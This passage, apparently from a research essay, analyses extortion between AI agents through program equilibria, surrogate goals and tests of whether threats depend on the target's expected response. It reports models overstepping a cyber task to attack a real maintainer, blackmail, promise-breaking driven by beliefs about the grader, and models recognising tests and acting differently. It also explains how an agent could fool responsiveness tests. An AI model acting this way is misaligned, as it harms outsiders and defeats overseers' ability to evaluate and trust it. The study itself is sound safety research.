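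Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is for each program to skip the simulation with a small probability ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If ε is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs averages 20 runs, including the one that ends it. The last run cooperates and the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

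With threats, the result depends on each program's default, which is what it does when it skips the simulation. If the adversary's default is to leave the target alone and hers is to refuse, every chain of simulations ends peacefully and he never threatens her. If his default is to threaten and hers is to pay, he always threatens her. If his default is to threaten and hers is to refuse, he threatens her about half the time. His rule is the same in all three cases, to threaten if she will pay, but the rarely used line that sets his default can decide whether she gets a threat.

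The target can simulate her actual encounter with the adversary to learn whether he would threaten her, but she already knows that once his threatening letter arrives. To learn whether his commitment depends on the response he predicts, she has to simulate an encounter that didn't happen, between him and someone who refuses.

Reading several programs at once is harder. If three programs each simulate the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε at 5%, that is 1.9, so one simulation grows to about 600 after ten rounds. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many more rounds each one simulates. They recover essentially all of Tennenholtz's equilibria this way, and prove that no simulation-based approach can recover them all without the shared sequence.

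They also wanted to punish programs whose choices depended on private random numbers. No program can detect such dependence in every case, so they check whether a program reads those numbers at all. A target could similarly check whether a program reads anything about her. If a program with no random element decides to threaten without reading anything about her, it would have threatened anyone. A program that does read about her might still have threatened anyone, since it could simulate her and then ignore the result.

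Simulation also assumes that the target has the right code. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the real code after sharing it. They add that simulation fails if the program can detect that it is being simulated. `impostor` exploits this by recognising `refuser` as a test.

### Proving what a program will do

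A proof about an adversary's source code can cover every target who refuses. Suppose a target pays only if she can prove that the adversary threatens everyone who refuses. She can prove this about `blind` in a line or two. She can't prove it about `impostor`, because it is false, so she refuses. `impostor` predicts this and doesn't threaten her.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search for proofs about each other. One is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and cooperates only if one of them shows that the other program will cooperate with it. If *k* is too small, the search can miss even simple facts. For example, a program limited to proofs of ten characters can't prove that a program that always defects will defect.

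Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Each has to prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on the other's proof, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Critch's version limits the length of the proofs. Write □ₙ*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *n* characters". If the system can prove that

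□_f(k) *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some threshold,

then it can prove *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some possibly higher threshold, provided *f* grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *k*. Here *p*[*k*] is the claim that two copies of DUPOC cooperate. A short enough proof of this claim would make both programs cooperate, so the claim would be true. The theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, and both programs find it. They never have to follow the regress down, because the proof refers to itself.

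The same reasoning can make a threat self-fulfilling. Suppose an adversary threatens if he can prove that the target will pay, and she pays if she can prove that he will threaten. A short enough proof that he threatens and she pays would make both happen, and for large enough *k* they do. If the two instead simulated each other, and the simulation ended in a peaceful move, he would leave her alone. He is responsive in both cases, and would not have threatened a target who simply refused.

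Critch and colleagues also show that seemingly generous programs can do badly. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates by default, yet two copies of it defect against each other. The researchers conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but couldn't prove it.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a specific proof system, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code that formalise the theory, and the proof checker Lean verified every theorem.

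They also refuted an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy. In it, a program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. The original answer was that this program and one that always cooperates would both cooperate. But a proof that the first program defects would also prove the implication, which is automatically true if that program doesn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the first program therefore defects against a harmless partner, which could badly surprise someone who wrote it to guard against exploitation.

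### What the target should do when she can't prove either answer

Rice's theorem limits all of these methods. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs are responsive and others are not, so the theorem applies to responsiveness. For example, an adversary's program might start a long calculation and threaten everyone if it finishes. Predicting whether it would threaten a refuser requires knowing whether the calculation ever ends, and no procedure can determine that for all calculations.

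Despite the theorem, a target can still classify `blind`, `forecaster` and many much longer programs. If she knows that a program always finishes, she can run it to see how it treats a particular refuser. But there are infinitely many possible refusers, and an adversary can deliberately write code that is hard to analyse.

Her default for code she can't follow therefore matters. If she pays only adversaries she can prove are blind, she never pays one whose code would have spared refusers, but she also refuses some blind committers and suffers the harm. If she refuses only adversaries she can prove are responsive, she avoids these mistaken refusals but gives responsive threateners a reason to write code that is hard to follow. The choice is especially hard with large neural networks because, as Cooper and colleagues note, proving anything about their output may be difficult or impossible.

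Even readable code can take a lot of work to check. One responsive adversary might threaten only if he finds a proof that the target will pay, while another might threaten unless he finds a proof that she will refuse. Both leave an obvious refuser alone, but if the target's code is too complicated for either to analyse, only the second threatens her.

The two adversaries also differ in how easily the target can confirm that they are responsive. The second spares a refuser because his search for a proof succeeds, so she can confirm it by producing the proof he would find. The first spares a refuser because his search fails, so she has to prove that no proof exists within his limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allowed, and how much longer is an open problem. A target with the same limit as the adversary may therefore be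 unable to prove that he is responsive, even though his code is a few lines long and she understands it perfectly.

### How being readable can help the adversary

Being able to read her adversary can leave a target worse off, but sometimes both sides gain. Kovařík and colleagues describe Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, they split a profit of $50,000, but it could instead keep the whole $150,000. Without more information, she leaves her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, then in one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

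But reading can also hurt the reader. In another of their games, she chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. Her payoff comes first:

| | He chooses left | He chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| She chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can read the other's source code, he chooses left, which is better for him whatever she does, so she chooses down and gets 2. If he knows that she will simulate him and choose her best reply, her simulation lets him move first, and he does better to choose right. She then chooses up, which gives her 1 and him 2.

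Threats work in much the same way. An extortionist's commitment device helps him only if the target knows about it, and a target who reads his code always does. Kovařík and colleagues find that in threat games and in Chicken, if one player is certain to simulate the other, the equilibrium that favours the simulating player disappears and only the one that favours the simulated player remains. This could still be an improvement if they would otherwise have crashed. The result assumes that the simulating player always makes her best reply, so it applies to a target who gives in to any real commitment. A target known to refuse such commitments doesn't give the adversary this advantage, but she suffers more harm from adversaries who commit without considering how she will respond.

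Letting both sides watch simulations doesn't rule out extortion either. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that the device doesn't run another. No agent can tell whether it is the real one. This is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, so agents can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who defected in an earlier simulation. But one agent can use the same punishment to demand, for example, that the other let itself be cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

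### Why the code was written

These methods all examine how the adversary's current program behaves, but he may have made his prediction before writing it. Suppose he tests a thousand people's programs, lists those who pay, and then writes a new program that threatens everyone on the list. The new program never runs anybody's code. If the target replaces her own program with `refuser` and leaves her name on the list, the new program still threatens her, so it looks blind to her response, even though she is on the list only because the adversary predicted that she would pay.

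The same problem arises with `blind`. One programmer might write it without considering how targets will respond, while another might write it because he expects targets to pay anyone who can't be influenced. The two programs are identical, so the target can't tell these cases apart by reading the code. The dispute about origins described earlier is over whether she should treat them differently. If she wants to, she needs other evidence.

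Records of how the program was developed could show whether the author's choice depended on how he expected targets to respond. A dated version history might show that he first wrote `forecaster`, found that targets refused it, and replaced it with `blind` the next day. His instructions to the programmers might include the reason, and his test results might show that he tried several versions and kept the most profitable. A version that has stayed the same since before he knew anything about targets would suggest that his choice didn't depend on their responses. But an author who knows that targets read these records can delete the early drafts, or write `blind` from the start because he already knows it is profitable, so a history that shows no dependence is weaker evidence than one that does.

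If the author is also a program, the target could in principle rerun it with the belief that targets refuse unconditional threats and see whether it still wrote `blind`. She would need a copy of the author as it was at the time, including everything it had learned. She would also have to change this one belief without the author recognising the situation as a test.

DiGiovanni describes a similar problem with promises. He imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, that could agree on a procedure for avoiding a damaging fight if their demands conflict. Clippy worries that Friendly will demand more once a fight is less dangerous. Friendly can promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had declined the procedure. To check that promise, Clippy has to work out how Friendly would have behaved with different beliefs, after many other things might have influenced its decision. That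 may be much harder than verifying that Friendly's current code limits its demand to half.

### Seeing only part of the code

Full access to an adversary's code will often be unrealistic. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only a probability distribution over which program they are facing. Their main theorem on this is that if every player can change what their program does without changing what others observe, the outcomes possible in equilibria where nobody randomises are the same as in the ordinary game without code. In their example, a target sees only how an adversary behaves on certain test cases. The adversary can do whatever he likes in any other case, so tests deter him only if he can't distinguish them from real encounters.

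In their experiments, eight programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with varying amounts of information. Each cooperates only if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. When the required confidence is 80% and the available information removes 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. If the programs require certainty, they can cooperate only when transparency is complete.

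Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because AI agents that are supposed to check on each other might collude instead. The experiments don't include threats, so we can't apply the 48% to extortion. But they suggest that a little more information may have no effect until it passes some threshold, and then have a large effect.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the harm when targets misjudge their adversaries. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is working on one way to do this, called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes in how the parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* introduced the idea for people who send representatives to act for them. For example,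 two countries about to fight over a territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each side as likely to get the territory as it would have been in the war.

A surrogate goal applies this to threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests giving an agent an extra, otherwise meaningless goal so that adversaries will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

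Suppose an extortionist would spend $5,000 on burning down a merchant's warehouse if she refused to pay him. She changes her negotiating program so that it responds to a threat to burn $4,900 of his own money exactly as it would to a threat to the warehouse. The new threat is just as effective and costs $100 less to carry out, so he switches to it. If her program then refuses and he follows through, he loses $4,900 and she still has her warehouse.

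This protects her only against adversaries who respond to the change. If someone has already written a program that burns down the warehouse of every merchant who refuses, her new goal won't affect what the program does. The new goal would help against later blind committers only if they chose their threats after learning about it.

Once her warehouse is safe, she has an incentive to make her program refuse more often. The extortionist can foresee this and keep threatening the warehouse. For this reason, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Reading her code would show him that her program treats the two threats alike, but not whether it would have refused as often without the surrogate goal. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not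 know how attractive each threat is to the other, which makes it hard to choose a surrogate that he will prefer.

A more general approach is renegotiation. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe programs that work as follows:

```
def renegotiator(other):
    if other is not a renegotiator:
        return my_default(other)
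    outcome = what our two defaults would do to each other
    if we both propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return my part of the improvement
    return my part of outcome
```

In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favourite slot, there is no meeting and both get 0. Renegotiators would fall back on the third slot, which gives each person the same 1 she would get by accepting the other's favourite.

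DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will want to use such a program, whatever she expects the other to demand, if she is sure that nobody will punish her for it. That condition is crucial because someone who knows that a failed demand will lead to the third slot instead of no meeting has less reason to make a modest demand. Others may agree to renegotiate only if they can confirm that the option hasn't raised her demands, which is the same promise that Friendly found so hard to prove.

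Other versions require less trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the parties play a substitute game for smaller stakes. In one example, an outcome worth *v* to a player in the original game is worth 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the substitute, so −100 becomes −47.5 and any outcome worth less than 5 improves. The ranking of outcomes stays the same, so players have no obvious reason to play differently, and everyone should prefer the substitute however they expect the game to go.

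Delayed commitments are meant to make commitment races less dangerous. Under one proposal, a shared system such as a blockchain registers commitments but makes them binding only after a fixed period. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken both commit to going straight, Alice one second before Bob, and each commitment becomes final after a minute. Before then, both submit a sealed decision on whether to withdraw, and only Bob, who committed later, may make his decision depend on the other driver's. He chooses to withdraw unless Alice does. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves and loses 20 instead of the 100 he would have lost in a crash.

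The decisions have to be sealed because, if drivers could prove early that they wouldn't withdraw, they would race to do so. To discourage leaks, anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. But Alice could get around this by announcing her decision publicly and having a trusted agent seal it for her without revealing the key. Bob might also go straight even though he came second, to seem ruthless to future opponents. And the delay works only for commitments made inside the system, so anyone who would gain by committing immediately has a reason to do it elsewhere.

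## Tests on language-model agents and inspection of their weights

Most AI agents now run on language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. The code that runs a neural network is short and usually not secret. It multiplies and adds long lists of numbers in much the same way whatever the network has learned. The agent's behaviour comes from the numbers themselves, called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

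One line of `forecaster` checks how the target would respond, but a neural network has no such line. If it predicts the target's response at all, the prediction comes from a great many weights, most of which are also used for other things. Different weights can also produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two of a network's units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. A target therefore can't conclude that two models would treat her differently just because their weights differ.

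Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that feeding one network's weights into another takes far too much computation and has no clear meaning. They propose that agents write their policies as source code, which language models can read. This helps when the code makes an agent's decisions, but many language-model agents decide as they go.

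Models partly make up for this because anyone with a copy of one can restart it from the same point as often as they like and change what it believes each time. Nobody could do the same with a kidnapper, by taking him back to the morning of the crime, convincing him that the family won't pay, and seeing whether he stays at home.

### The ideal test

Suppose an agent has found something embarrassing about a company and can either threaten to publish it or do nothing. An experimenter saves everything the agent has seen so far and restarts the agent from that point several hundred times. In half of the reruns the agent believes that the company will pay, and in the other half that it will refuse. The secret, the sum demanded, the cost of publishing and the agent's instructions stay the same. The experimenter counts how often the agent makes the threat in each half.

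If the agent threatens 60% of the time when it expects payment and 6% when it expects refusal, about nine in ten of its threats depend on expecting payment. By the earlier formula, refusing gives the target a smaller expected loss when the demand, as a fraction of the harm, is larger than the second rate divided by the first. Here that ratio is 0.1, so a target whom the agent predicts correctly should refuse any demand above a tenth of the harm. If the rates were 60% and 57%, she should pay any demand below 95% of the harm.

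The test can be rerun many times, whereas a kidnapper's victim has only one kidnapping to learn from. With 300 reruns for each belief, a measured rate of 6% would usually be within three percentage points of the true rate.

The experimenter should also vary what the agent believes about companies in general. An agent that sends the same threat to everyone, like the webcam fraudster, wouldn't change its behaviour if it learned that one company refuses, but it might stop if it learned that nearly all of them do. If the agent has already bound itself to make threats, she has to restart it from a point before it did so.

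Even a perfect version of this test examines only the agent. If its operator has told it to threaten every company it finds, it will threaten equally often under both beliefs and look blind. But the operator may have written that instruction because companies usually pay. Training can have the same effect. If a developer trained the agent on simulated negotiations in which threats worked, and it now makes them out of habit, its threats depend on how those simulated targets responded, much as the bull's charge may depend on how other animals once reacted. The developer could repeat the training with targets that refuse, but this would take far more work than changing a sentence.

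### Replays of a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has run a test of this form on a real incident, though it varied a different belief. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

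The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, and made up to 16 additions suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with a tool that invented realistic responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

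After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 edits, it went on to attack in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The last result shows that replays can detect when behaviour depends on something, because one added section cut attacks from every run to about one in eight. (With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.) The failure of the other edits to reduce attacks is therefore some evidence that the attacks did not depend on what those edits changed.

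But these replays test whether the attack depended on the target being simulated, not whether it depended on the target's predicted response. The researchers didn't vary the maintainer's predicted response, so we can't tell whether the model would still have attacked if it had predicted resistance.

It is also unclear whether the edits changed the belief that guided the attack. A model can answer that the maintainer is real when asked and still treat him as simulated while it works. The ideal test has the same problem. If an agent threatens a company after reading that the company never pays, its threat may not depend on how it expects the company to respond, or it may not have taken in what it read. Asking the agent what it expects doesn't settle which explanation is right, because Mythos 5 answered correctly and attacked anyway.

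Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while some of the other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. These reasons are the closest the study comes to measuring responsiveness. A model that gives up when an attack looks unlikely to work might also leave alone a target it expects to refuse, whereas one that gives up because the attack is wrong should leave the target alone even if it expects the target to pay.

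### Training two copies to believe opposite things

A model may not believe a sentence added to its instructions, or may recognise it as part of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through training. They tested whether models do what their developers intend or whatever is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as the two blackmailers send identical letters.

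The researchers generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

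| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, and much of this dependence developed during training. Nobody in the experiment made or received a threat, so it didn't test whether a threat depends on the target's predicted response, but the design could easily be adapted to do so. One copy of a model could learn that a certain kind of company pays extortionists, and another copy could learn that it refuses.

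In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, probably because they all discussed honesty so much. Without a second copy for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the whole drop to the grader's supposed preferences.

A model can also infer one party's preferences from another's. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. The researchers therefore always gave the two parties opposite preferences. In an experiment on threats, documents about companies that refuse to pay might similarly lead the model to infer that these companies also call the police, and it might make fewer threats for that reason. To rule this out, the companies in both sets of documents could call the police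 equally often.

The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trying to please, but in three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method. Anyone testing for responsiveness could check their test the same way, by training one agent to threaten only likely payers and another to threaten everyone, and seeing whether the test distinguishes them.

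### Blackmail and coercion by models

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed leading models will resort to blackmail in hypothetical settings. But a high rate of blackmail doesn't by itself show that the model would have spared the victim if it had expected him to refuse. An experimenter could test this by changing only how the victim had responded to an earlier threat. If she also changed how much harm the secret would do him, she couldn't tell which change had affected the rate of blackmail.

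Smith and colleagues know of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents. In their experiments, one agent tries to get another to approve a request or agree to a meeting time. They instructed the first agent to use coercion and gave it tools that could harm the second agent's interests. Because the first agent made threats on instruction, it might have threatened even a target that always refused. The study is more informative about how targets respond. Where the second agent's job was to review requests, coercion raised approvals by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception. The second agent also had extra chances to approve in these runs, which may account for part of each increase. The second agent never gave a threat as its reason for approving.

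Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested models as targets in 101 scenarios. They wanted a model, like the merchant's negotiating program in the previous section, to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an equally expensive threat against its owner. Simply instructing the model to do this worked much worse than training it on examples or splitting the job into three separate prompts. The first prompt detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version. The third prompt therefore leaves out that the original threat was harmless to the model's owner, information that might have made the model less willing to give in.

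The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. This suggests that, for getting an agent to follow a fixed policy on threats, controlling what it sees can work better than telling it how to behave.

An adversary can also run experiments on targets. If a target's agent runs on a model that anyone can use, the adversary can send that model a thousand practice threats before he makes a real one. He will then predict the agent's response accurately and know which disguises work on it.

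### Models reading each other's programs

A target might use one model to judge another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict a program's behavior from its source code. The models had to say whether each of 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

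The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar names. Models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices. These were 2025 models, and current ones would presumably do better.

Predicting responsiveness is harder because it requires two predictions, one for a target who pays and one for a target who refuses. A model that gets each right 88% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right about 77% of the time. Even a 12% error rate can be too high. In the earlier example, with a demand of 10 and a harm of 100, classifying adversaries beat paying everyone only if the target wrongly refused fewer than about 11% of the blind committers.

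In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. Some copies had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the copies instructed to deceive often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent, and they did not score much better than their opponents. This is mildly reassuring about the risk from disguised programs, but the games were small and included no threats.

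The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the models mostly took account of their opponents when writing the next program, instead of having the program read the opponent's code as it ran. A target who saw only the latest program might therefore think that it ignored her, because she couldn't learn from the code that the model had written it in response to her earlier play.

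### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The games lasted 329 turns in total and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

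| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| Turns that mention unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent announcements as not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It went further than announced 70% of the time at the middle level, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, and 60% of the time at the highest level. Its opponents could have found this pattern in their records of earlier turns but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 interpreted the mismatches as "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation, whereas Payne considers them a deliberate strategy.

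Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". This resembles Nixon's madman strategy, which also had little success. Gemini won only a third of its games, the fewest of the three models. But Payne's instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of this reasoning may have come from the role. The figures show that models can exploit a reputation for unpredictability, but are weaker evidence that they would try to acquire one.

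The simulation also included real malfunctions, occasionally replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one and telling only that player. The opponent could not tell the accident from a decision and, unlike Petrov, had no radar to settle the matter later. The players sometimes took advantage of this. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A target who correctly identifies a malfunction may therefore still face an adversary who welcomes it.

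A reputation for bluffing caused the opposite mistake. In one game, GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took. On the last turn, it announced and chose a wide nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had cited the earlier bluffs and predicted a conventional attack.

No player in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, even the smallest. After a player took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Yet every game included nuclear threats or displays by at least one side. If the models based their threats on accurate predictions of each other's responses, we might expect fewer threats. But they may have overestimated the chance of a concession, or wanted only to get the opponent to de-escalate, which sometimes worked.

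Payne's records could help distinguish these explanations, because each player wrote down a prediction before acting. One could check whether players threatened less when they predicted the opponent would stand firm. Restarting the same turn with a different prediction would be a better test, because a desperate position might otherwise cause both the pessimistic prediction and the threat.

### Reading a model's internal activity

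Researchers can also look inside a model while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that detects whether the network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Newer tools translate this activity into text. Suppose an agent is drafting a threat, and such a tool produces the phrase "they will probably pay to keep this quiet". This would be evidence that the agent had predicted payment, even if it never wrote the prediction down.

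Finding a prediction of the target's response in an agent's internal activity wouldn't show that its threat depended on that prediction, because an agent that would make the threat regardless can also notice that its target is likely to pay. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic that illustrates both steps. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, even where neither its instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers pushed the internal activity of another model, Claude Fable 5, away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its scores fell. An experimenter could try the same with an agent's representation of how the target will respond.

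Failing to find a prediction is weaker evidence. The tool may have missed it, or the agent may have made it hours earlier, when it was choosing whom to threaten. An agent that threatens out of habit may not predict anything at the time, even if it acquired the habit because targets gave in during training.

A translation of a model's internal activity into text can be incomplete or wrong, so a target shouldn't rely on it alone. Inspection may also miss hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

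### Checking which model is running

A target still needs to know that the model she inspected is the one threatening her. An adversary could show her a harmless model and run another, just as he could supply fake source code. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file of weights that changes if any weight does, can help her check. But hardware or an inspector she trusts must compute it on the machine running the model that threatens her, because the adversary could otherwise send her the fingerprint of the harmless file.

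The fingerprint also has to cover any additions to the model. Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs of some of their models by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. A fingerprint of the original file would not have revealed the change.

Knowing the agent's weights is not enough either. In AISI's replays, an agent with the same weights attacked in every run or in 3 of 25, depending on one section of text. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. So the target also needs to check the agent's instructions, its stored notes and the tools it can use.

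The program around the model also matters. Suppose a program uses one model to predict whether each company would pay, and sends a threat only if the prediction is yes. A second model, which doesn't receive the prediction, writes the letter. A target who inspects only the second model will find that it threatens every company it is given, although the system as a whole is responsive. Conversely, a program could collect careful predictions from a model and then threaten every company anyway.

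She could also send the same questions to the running system and to her inspected copy and compare the answers. Differences larger than chance would explain show that the running system no longer matches her copy, but the adversary may still be using a different model for real threats even if the answers match.

### Models that recognise a test

Any of these experiments can mislead if the model realises it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two versions of this problem. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because it expects no real harm. A model that thinks it is in an alignment test, which checks whether it acts as its developers intend, may behave better than usual. In their 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were made up. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%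 of runs. Newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often and also attacked less, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic adds that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

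Højmark and colleagues trained a belief into a model, which removes one clue that the model is being tested, but not all of them. In some of their examples, a model identified the grader's supposed preference as a trap and did what the leadership wanted. A model that seeks the grader's approval has a reason to behave as if it doesn't when the test is meant to reveal this.

A responsive threatener has a similar reason to seem blind. Suppose an agent would threaten 60% of likely payers and no likely refusers. If it recognises half of the experimenter's reruns as tests, and in those threatens refusers as often as payers, the experimenter will measure threat rates of 60% for payers and 30% for refusers. She will conclude that refusing only halves the number of threats, when it would actually prevent all of them, and that a target should therefore pay any demand below half of the threatened harm.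 `impostor` fools `sorter` in the same way, except that this agent doesn't need to know exactly what the test looks like. An agent that made no threats when it suspected a test would instead mislead her by seeming harmless.

### Reasons that models give

Asking the agent why it made the threat, or reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand, would be easier, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that the model was reasoning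 towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

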